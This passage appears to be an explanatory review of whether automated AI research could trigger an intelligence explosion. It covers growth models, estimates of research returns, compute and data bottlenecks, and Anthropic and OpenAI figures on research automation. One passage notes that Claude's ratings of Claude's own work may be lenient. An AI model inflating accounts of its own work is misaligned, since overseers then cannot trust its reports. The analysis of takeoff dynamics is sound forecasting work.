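The growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. It has doubled when half the time has gone, and is ten times its starting value when 90 per cent has gone. With p at 1.1, the growth rate would only double in the first four and a half years. It would reach ten times its starting value after about eight years, with eleven months left. With p at 1.45, it would reach that level in less than two years, with about ten weeks left.

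Leitl's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is therefore only half right. There is a critical point, which in this model is r = 1, but crossing it need not be dramatic. If p creeps up to 1.01, the singularity is about 90 years away, and a person could live a whole life past the threshold without noticing an abrupt change.

The equation also makes it easy to forget how much improvement has to happen along the way. The pace rises in proportion to A^(p − 1). With p at 1.45, A has grown about 170-fold by the time progress is ten times as fast. With p at 1.1, it has grown ten-billion-fold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient, after AI has taken over AI research, before it hits effective limits. If the true figure is a million and p is 1.1, progress never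 gets beyond about four times its starting pace, so the singularity in the equation is irrelevant. If p is 1.45, the same million-fold improvement is enough for a 500-fold pace. (These figures leave out any jump in speed at the moment when AI takes over from people.)

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity. Researchers use these curves because the curves might fit much of the climb better than an exponential would, just as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that later runs out of food.

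### Growth that beats every exponential and never becomes infinite

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without having a singularity. The growth equation excludes this case only because it uses a power of A.

Suppose instead that the yearly improvement is proportional to A × log A. The logarithm counts how many times A has doubled, so the percentage growth rate rises with every doubling. The tenth doubling takes about a tenth as long as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as long. A eventually overtakes any exponential. But the total time for all the doublings is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This sum grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 together come to more than a half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. A therefore reaches every finite level eventually, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time.

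If the rate of improvement is proportional to A × (log A)², the doublings take times proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The sum of these numbers stays below 1.65 however many doublings there are, so there is again a singularity.

Ord's general test, which he calls the blow-up condition, works in the same way. The time A needs to gain a small amount is that amount divided by A's rate of improvement. There is a singularity if these times add up to a finite total as A goes to infinity, provided that improvement never stops on the way.

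| Yearly improvement proportional to | Time taken by successive doublings | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| A^0.5 | each 1.4 times as long as the last | No |
| A | all equal | No |
| A × log A | roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | No |
| A × (log A)² | roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … | Yes |
| A^1.1 | each 93 per cent as long as the last | Yes |
| A² | each half as long as the last | Yes |

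Ord suggests one way AI research could follow A × log A. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution grows slowly with the size of the community because they learn a little from one another, the logarithm appears naturally. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred the same law years earlier because it avoids the infinity. But the range of laws between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and Ord admits that the slightest tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of it. This argument is therefore minor on its own, and his stronger one is about time.

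### The length of each step

The growth equation treats feedback as instantaneous, so that every gain in A immediately helps to produce the next one. Real feedback takes time to go round a loop. Ord's example is a microphone 30 metres from its own loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Similarly, an AI that designs a better training method may have to wait months for the next model to be trained with it. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

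If the generation time is constant, there can be no singularity, because only finitely many steps fit into any finite period and each step adds a finite amount. This is true however much ability, A, grows per step. For example, if each system's gain equals the square of its ability, A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date, although the continuous version of the equation has a singularity. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some positive minimum.

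Under Ord's Singularity Theorem, any stepwise loop has a singularity if and only if, over infinitely many generations, the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A do not. If the generation times shrink too slowly for their total to be finite, there is no singularity, however large the gains are.

He illustrates this with two extreme loops. Working out some numbers for them shows that whether a loop has a singularity has little to do with what people would experience. Start A at 1 and measure time in years. In the first loop, step n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The step times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity, but after two years and one month A is a number with 620 digits. In the second loop, step n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity after about a hundred years, but in the first 99 years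 A only reaches about 416, an average growth rate of about 6 per cent a year.

Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gives a more realistic example. In its model, the price of computing power halves every four years as long as people do the research. Money then buys artificial computer scientists, who make the price fall faster, so the same money buys more of them. How soon their number becomes infinite depends on the budget. If a year's spending would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the entire human community of computer scientists, it takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such a result usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and he used the model to argue for a hundredfold expansion.

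Ord simplifies this to the series of doublings that Yudkowsky also used, in which the first step takes two years and growth reaches infinity after four years. Each generation takes half as long as the last, so the total time is finite, while the gains have no limit. The series therefore comfortably meets both of the theorem's conditions.

Now suppose that no step can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory or a training run needs that long. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, as before, but every later doubling also takes three months. Growth then becomes exponential, with no singularity. It is still fast: computers become sixteen times faster each year, a gain that would take eight years at the original rate of one doubling every two years. Ten years after the start, they are more than 500 million times faster, compared with 32 times faster at the original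 rate.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. The version in which the doubling time never falls below three months doesn't meet that definition. That would hardly have reassured Leitl, since sixteenfold growth every year would still be hard-edged by any reasonable standard. Whether capabilities become mathematically infinite is therefore mostly irrelevant to Leitl's dispute.

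How short generation times could become is a practical question whose answer differs between loops. In Ord's examples, inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving how a model is first trained takes months, and rewriting the software that surrounds a model and organises its work takes seconds. But the very short loops improve only a small part of the system. An AI that kept redesigning its surrounding software while the model inside stayed the same would probably soon run out of useful changes.

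*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) points out that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient. If AI used those gains to finish sooner, training would become a smaller and smaller obstacle. Tom Davidson (2025) tried to estimate the delay from retraining in a rough research note for the research group Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* If the initial training run lasts 100 days, he finds that retraining makes a software intelligence explosion take about three times as long, and that it lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are extreme. If the initial run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months. These figures are tentative and come from a simple model. If they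 are roughly right, retraining would give people considerably more time to react, but an explosion of a few months would still take only perhaps a year, which is not a soft takeoff.

### What is A?

Whether growth looks explosive also depends on what A measures. Growth that compounds steadily on one scale is a straight line on the logarithm of that scale, as with chess ratings. Ord concludes that whether growth is "faster than exponential" depends partly on the scale. This makes it harder to spot an explosion by checking whether a benchmark curve bends upwards.

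A singularity is more robust. If A passes every limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

But some pairs of scales disagree even about whether growth reaches infinity. Suppose A is the average time an AI works before making a mistake, and another measure is the percentage of answers it gets right. If the AI becomes perfectly reliable next June, A becomes infinite without anything impossible happening, while the other measure just reaches 100 per cent. Hutter's chess program, whose score became infinite on a suitable scale, is another example. Ord thinks that a popular measure from the AI evaluator METR is similar. It records the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. An infinite score would mean that the AI could do that kind of task without ever failing, but it could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having new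 ideas.

The derivation of p measures progress by efficiency, and the equation L = C × A treats doubling a program's efficiency as equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, objects that on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's most accomplished researchers. The paper therefore separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. This objection seems right, and it suggests that the standard model overestimates the value of extra copies. However, the model also leaves out the gains from making the AI more intelligent. Ord calls the process it describes a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower limit, since the AI could also work on its intelligence.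 It isn't obvious which error is larger.

Cunningham and colleagues raise a related possibility, that AI might improve very fast at AI research and much more slowly at everything else. The feedback would then be real, and A might grow arbitrarily fast, but people outside the laboratories might see relatively little of the improvement for some time.

### How such growth ends

Ord expects that something would stop the growth before it became infinite. The usual suggestion is a ceiling on A, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world and would fail to predict chaotic systems. But growth could stop much lower, at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or because of a lack of training data on some subjects or a weakness in the AI that began the process. An explosion therefore might not end in anything close to omniscience.

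He thinks that a floor on generation time would probably limit growth before the ceiling on A does. If each cycle improves A by a fixed percentage, growth would start as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times would fall and growth would accelerate, faster than any exponential. Once generation times could fall no further, growth would settle into a new exponential at machine speed, then level off as A neared its ceiling. Only the accelerating phase resembles the curves with a singularity, and someone who fitted such a curve to it would wrongly predict that A would become infinite.

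This makes early warning difficult. Suppose that an AI's score rises by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. Ord points out that this pattern, if it continued, would never produce a singularity, though it would multiply the score about 310 times in a year. Many people would still read those three months as the start of one. A singularity depends on the whole course of the growth, so no measurement over a limited period can settle whether one will occur. A measured p above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 is some evidence against. But near the boundary tiny differences decide the outcome, and the available measurements are rough. Ord suggests that it may be good policy to make the leading AI companies report their generation times, which are at least easier to measure than intelligence.

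In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, with some stress on "probably". But he does not conclude that it would be safe. At the end of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human rate, along with many of the dangers of an explosion.

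Solomonoff had imagined even faster progress. He asked his readers to suppose that relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and large computers had all arrived in a single year, the pace he expected from a scientific community a hundred times as large. He assumed that a hundred times as many researchers would work a hundred times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they would work only ten times as fast, as in Ord's case. At that pace, a law that took eighteen months to pass would take effect after fifteen years' worth of research.

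## Would diminishing returns or scarce computing power stop the feedback?

If AI does all the research and no new chips are added, progress accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Most central estimates of r from the history of AI fall between 1 and 2, with margins of error that reach well below 1. But computing power grew enormously over that period, so the estimates may be too high for one in which the number of AI systems doing research grows while the supply of chips stays fixed.

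### Measuring the returns

The basic method estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose the number of researchers in a field doubles every two years, and the computing power needed to train a program to a given standard halves every sixteen months. Over four years, research effort doubles twice and efficiency doubles three times, so r is 1.5. This method gives the right answer only if both rates have been fairly steady.

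Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied a more elaborate version of this method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They had no count of researchers, so they used the number of papers published each year instead. They measured output using existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had improved. They started with a wide range of possible values of r and narrowed it to those that fitted the data. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9.

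Language models had the highest estimate, with a 90 per cent credible interval of 1.07 to 3.21. If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 90 per cent chance of lying in that range. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so only the interval for language models excludes feedback that dies out. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a review of the evidence by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), reports these intervals. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

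The estimates of r hold only if the model is right, and Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that this is a big assumption. They measured research input by counting papers in a single field, which misses relevant work done in others. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which let a signal skip some of a network's layers, and that idea draws heavily on computer vision research. If the uncounted research grew more slowly than the counted research, the true r is higher than the estimate. For research output, they had only one average growth rate per field, so they had to assume that progress was constant.

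In Jones's equation λ should be at most 1, but the estimates also put it above 1, suggesting that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill hope that r, the ratio of λ to β, is more reliable than either exponent separately. Perhaps it is, but an equation that fits the past only with an implausible λ is a poor guide to a future in which research labour grows a thousandfold, especially since economists designed it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year.

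Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't depend on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight because that is roughly its share of research spending. These figures give an r of about 0.96. This method has a similar problem, because it ignores everything OpenAI learned from outsiders.

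Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had argued in March 2025 that the returns might well be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Thomas Houlden developed the estimate further in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start from a figure of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it in five steps:

- They double it to 2.8, because a more efficient training method also produces a more capable AI.
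- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the initial training, such as fine-tuning.
- They lower it to 3, because experiments would no longer get more computing power every year.
- They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer collect the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware makes available.
- They lower it to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by 2030.

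The estimate is only slightly above 1, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and each step behind it is reasonable but partly a guess. The first step doubles the figure, a compromise between small experiments, which suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 would have made the final estimate about 1.0.

### Progress that came from bigger computers

The adjustment for hardware scale may be the most important of the five, because some of the apparent gains from better software depend on having more chips. An algorithm can help very little on a small computer and a great deal on a large one. If researchers credit the whole improvement to the algorithm, they overestimate what software research can achieve without more hardware.

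An earlier study estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed or reversed the main innovations of that period in a small modern model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the gains overlapped, and the actual improvement was only 7.9-fold.

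The largest single gain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This gain grew with scale. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed about an eighth as much computing power as the LSTM, and to reach a higher level, about a twenty-ninth. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. A corrected rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data also mattered more at larger scales. Together, these two changes supplied 88 per cent, measured on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold improvement by 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

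The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), tiny by today's standards, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from far smaller models. Even so, the experiments support a worry about r. If most of the gains appeared because computing power kept growing, then AI systems doing research around the clock on a fixed supply of chips might produce far fewer of them.

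Cunningham and colleagues accept that the standard measure of algorithmic progress is wrong for this reason, but they suggest another explanation for the pattern. Laboratories expected ever larger computers, so they looked for algorithms that would suit those machines. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have looked for algorithms that used those chips better, as university researchers already do. On this view, past progress depended on scale because researchers sought that kind of progress. Nobody has shown how much progress they would have made by looking for algorithms suited to a fixed supply of chips.

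### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI research needs both thinking and experiments, and experiments need chips. If AI supplies almost unlimited thinking, progress depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and ten computers, and each discovery takes a week of one researcher's time and a week of one computer's time. The laboratory makes ten discoveries a week, and hiring a million more researchers wouldn't increase that number. Economists call inputs like these complements. If a researcher could instead replace an experiment with ten weeks of careful reasoning, thinking and experiments would be substitutes. A million more researchers could then do the equivalent of 100,000 extra experiments a week, and having only ten computers would hardly matter.

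Economists measure the cases in between by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for perfect complements and rises as one input becomes easier to exchange for the other. The table shows by what factor total research effort would grow if AI multiplied the thinking while the chips stayed the same. It uses a standard model that gives the two inputs equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 1,000 times the thinking | 1,000,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
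|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 | 320,000 | no limit |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however good the AI is, but that ceiling can be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, uses a value of 0.83 to illustrate the economists' objection. It finds that, at this value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about thirty times faster, which would still fit about thirty years' worth of progress into one year.

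With an elasticity of exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but a fixed supply of chips still weakens the feedback. Ho and Whitfill show that r must then be multiplied by the share of research effort that comes from thinking. They put that share at about a third, which brings all their central estimates of r below 1. Davidson and Houlden also assume an elasticity of 1, but their adjustment for computing power only lowers r from 4 to 3. If they had divided 4 by three instead, their final figure would have been about 0.5 rather than 1.2, and they would have expected progress to slow down.

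They make a smaller cut because the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments that laboratories can run has never grown much from year to year. A period in which that number didn't grow at all would therefore be less of a change than it seems. This is a fair point about the past, but it also implies that the scarcest input to AI research is computing power, which extra AI researchers can't supply.

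Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A laboratory that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee.

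The laboratories bought many more chips, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that estimate is right, the two are good substitutes, and scarce chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that an experiment is informative only if it is close in size to the largest models. Useful experiments then have to grow as those models grow, and the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford. Computing power became cheaper, but the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. On this assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. An explosion would then require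 new ideas to become so much easier to find as software improved that even a fixed number of human researchers would cause one.

More efficient algorithms may not remove this limit. Each experiment needs less computing power, but the best models also become more powerful for the same number of chips, so experiments have to use more powerful models to match. Better predictions of large-scale results from small experiments would help. Researchers already make such predictions to some extent, and AI might make them much better.

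We can't tell from the data which of the two answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much computing for research as for training, in every year. They took the ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and experiments used the other 90 per cent. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed the same throughout, but nobody knows whether it did.

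That assumption also creates a problem for the lower estimate, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant for a decade. If such experiments were a hard bottleneck, hiring more researchers would have achieved nothing during that decade, yet software kept improving at a roughly steady rate. This could happen only if ideas weren't getting harder to find, which contradicts most of the other evidence. The truth is probably somewhere between the two estimates, and within that range the feedback could either lead to an explosion or die out.

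In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) and his team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithms that help most at large scale also tend to need the most computing power to discover and test. This gives some support to the view that scarce computing power would limit the feedback. However, computing power per researcher has risen by orders of magnitude without either computing power or researchers becoming useless, which would be surprising if the two were strong complements in the simple sense. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, and that seems right.

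### Data

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. People also cannot easily write demonstrations for an AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have avoided this problem by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from those a computer can check.

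AI research suits this method fairly well, since an AI can change a program, run it and see whether it got faster. Biology suits it much less, because testing an idea requires slow and expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data might therefore leave the feedback intact but limit much of its effect to subjects where results can be checked quickly and at low cost. Beren Millidge, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. If so, past gains in software efficiency are a doubtful guide to what AI could achieve by inventing better algorithms, though AI might also be good at making better data.

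### Work that only people can do

Estimates of r usually assume that AI has taken over all of AI research. In practice, AI will be able to do some tasks long before others. If it can't shorten ten of the days in Thorstad's hundred-day project, the project can go at most ten times faster. But if the next AI can reduce those ten days to one, the project can go up to a hundred times faster. Whether the tasks AI can't yet do stop the feedback depends on how quickly it learns to do them.

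*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, finds that this requires both the share of research tasks that only people can do and the computing power needed to run the AI to fall fast enough. Neither can make up for the other. A billion copies of an AI are no use for a task that none of them can do. If AI learns to do more tasks but needs as much computing power as before, the same chips have to be divided among more tasks. As AI takes over tasks, people can move to the ones that remain. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, halving the human-only share raises the ceiling on research about sixfold.

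Tadepalli estimates r separately for the two requirements, capability and efficiency, and both values must be above 1 for an explosion. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months. He combines that trend with an assumption about the mix of long and short research tasks and gets an r of 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency he gets 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When he varied his inputs at random within their uncertainty, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of cases.

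These are nearly even odds, but his finding about the source of the uncertainty is more useful. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than everything else in the model combined. An explosion never happened in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 per cent of cases in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, although AI companies could presumably measure it for their own models.

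The 49 per cent estimate does not account for a shortage of computing power for experiments or for training. If either shortage is serious, the true probability is lower.

Faster chip development could relieve such a shortage. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, examines the effect of automating research on both software and hardware. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, doing this fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. But nobody has good data on which tasks those would be. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a financial loop already operates inside AI companies, in which better AI earns the money for more chips. These loops make it less likely that scarce chips would stop the feedback for good, but they are slower than a loop that runs through software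 alone because they require new factories and data centres.

### How much can happen at once?

Jones's equation also wrongly puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With enough researchers, it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, but real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. This fault matters most when the number of researchers grows very fast.

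Ho and Whitfill describe a different equation proposed by the economist Philip Trammell, who has since written a paper on the subject, *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026). In his equation, the current quality of the software and the amount of research are complements. At any given level of software, progress has a maximum speed no matter how many researchers are working, and only better software can raise that limit. This equation seems more realistic for an abrupt change in which millions of AI researchers start work in the same month, but it is harder to estimate, so nobody can yet say how low the limit is.

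Training runs are the most obvious delay, since they can take three months or more. Davidson roughly estimates that retraining would make an intelligence explosion last two or three times as long, which suggests that it would slow the feedback without stopping it. Developers can also keep improving a model after its initial training without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much improvement this allows.

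### What productivity gain would be enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI would have to raise the productivity of AI research for the acceleration to sustain itself.

They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Past models suggest that gaining one point requires software about 15 per cent more efficient. They also assume that r is 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. On that assumption, making software 15 per cent more efficient takes 15 per cent more research effort. If an AI that scores one point higher makes the laboratory 15 per cent more productive, it supplies the extra effort needed to gain the next point. A larger productivity gain would make progress accelerate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been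 at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

The best available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet was released in February 2025, there was no clear sign that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and engineers' work is only part of research. They conclude that the feedback has been getting stronger but is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

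The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain because it depends on r. If r were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, the threshold would be about 8 per cent, and the reported gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. If r were 0.5, the threshold would be about 31 per cent. The reported gain is also an average over 16 points, and the gain from the latest few may be larger.

One experiment suggests that current AI systems quickly run out of good ideas. METR set AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, a task on which human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of improvement. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress had nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. They seem to have found the easy ideas first and then met diminishing returns. The result comes from a single run on one narrow task, so it is better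 evidence of a weakness in those agents than of a limit on AI research.

### How large would the effect be?

Davidson and Houlden simulated AI progress after AI took over AI research, with chips held fixed and no pauses for safety checks. In the simulation, they replaced every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They ran it many times, drawing r and three other uncertain quantities at random, and counted how often progress reached a given speed.

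| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These figures refer to overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of it, so making three years of overall progress through software alone would require six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

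The 60 per cent figure doesn't require r to be above 1. In the simulations, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, typically 8, when AI takes over. An eightfold speedup initially produces about four years of overall progress per year. If r is below 1, progress then slows, but three years' worth may already have happened.

The size of the jump is therefore crucial, but there is little evidence about it. In one survey, five researchers guessed how much abundant AI labour would speed up AI progress, and their answers ranged from a factor of 2 to 20. A reader of the version posted on LessWrong complained that such inputs are guesses, and that the formal presentation could make people mistake them for evidence. The complaint is fair, although Davidson and Houlden also say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

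Chan and colleagues do a simpler calculation, averaging Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields to get a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, as it does now, progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

They attach the conditions that r stays at that level and no other bottleneck appears. The calculation also uses the implausible λ. Keeping r the same but reducing λ to 1, the highest value that makes sense, lengthens the 17 months to about 23. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, it takes about three years, and software has to become about a million times more efficient in that time instead of about 360 times. Davidson and Houlden think software could reach its limits after as little as a million-fold improvement, so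 r might well have fallen below 1 by then.

But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and include no jump when AI takes over the research. If software progress first jumped eightfold, it would need to speed up by only another 25% to be ten times as fast as today. Even with λ at 0.6, that last 25% would take about a month.

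## How far has AI research been automated, and has progress sped up?

By late 2026 AI does a great deal of AI research. The companies that build AI publish figures on how much of the work it does, how much faster research goes, and how much faster the models improve. One of these figures can be large while another is small. AI could write all of a laboratory's code without speeding up research if the staff spent their days checking the code. Research could also go twice as fast while models improved at the old pace, if ideas had become twice as hard to find.

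### How much of the work AI does

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The company counts only lines it can trace to Claude, and the remainder includes automatically generated files, so people wrote less than 20 per cent by hand.

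Code is only part of research, so in September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tried to cover the rest as well. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without any person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

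Anthropic's own models rated the company's AI research and development, using Slack messages and other internal records. They put 26 per cent of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. (A Reuters report by Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives a starting figure of 1 per cent in March, which is consistent with this rise.) AI led or collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of the work was at AL5.

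The exact figure is somewhat doubtful because Claude was judging Claude. A lenient judge would inflate it, and conversations about what to try next leave fewer records than code does. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in half a year is probably real, since leniency alone can't explain it unless the judge or the records also changed. But AL4 is a cut-off, so if much of the work was just below it in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a large share above it.

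The share of the work that AI does is also a poor guide to how much research has sped up. If Claude led 26 per cent of the work, measured by time, and did that part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the running time of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by writing and running programs. In mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time, or about 25 hours, for every working day of human labour. That is roughly one agent running round the clock for each person at work. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

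Agents log hours of work whether or not they succeed, so OpenAI also had an AI classifier check whether they had completed their tasks. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. In July, OpenAI had judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

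At both companies, then, people still chose what to work on.

### How much faster research goes

The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, finds that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's overall output. For example, in a simple model that gives equal weight to coding and everything else, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output, the square root of eight.

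Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful. Many people at Anthropic thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and only about equal by mid-2026. If Claude also needs more lines than a person for the same job, the gain is even smaller.

OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any earlier month since tracking began in January 2025. However, the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so AI may account for only part of the increase.

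Employees' own estimates are much higher. Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. By October, informal Slack polls put the figure at around twelvefold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and an individual's gain in output isn't the same as the whole company's.

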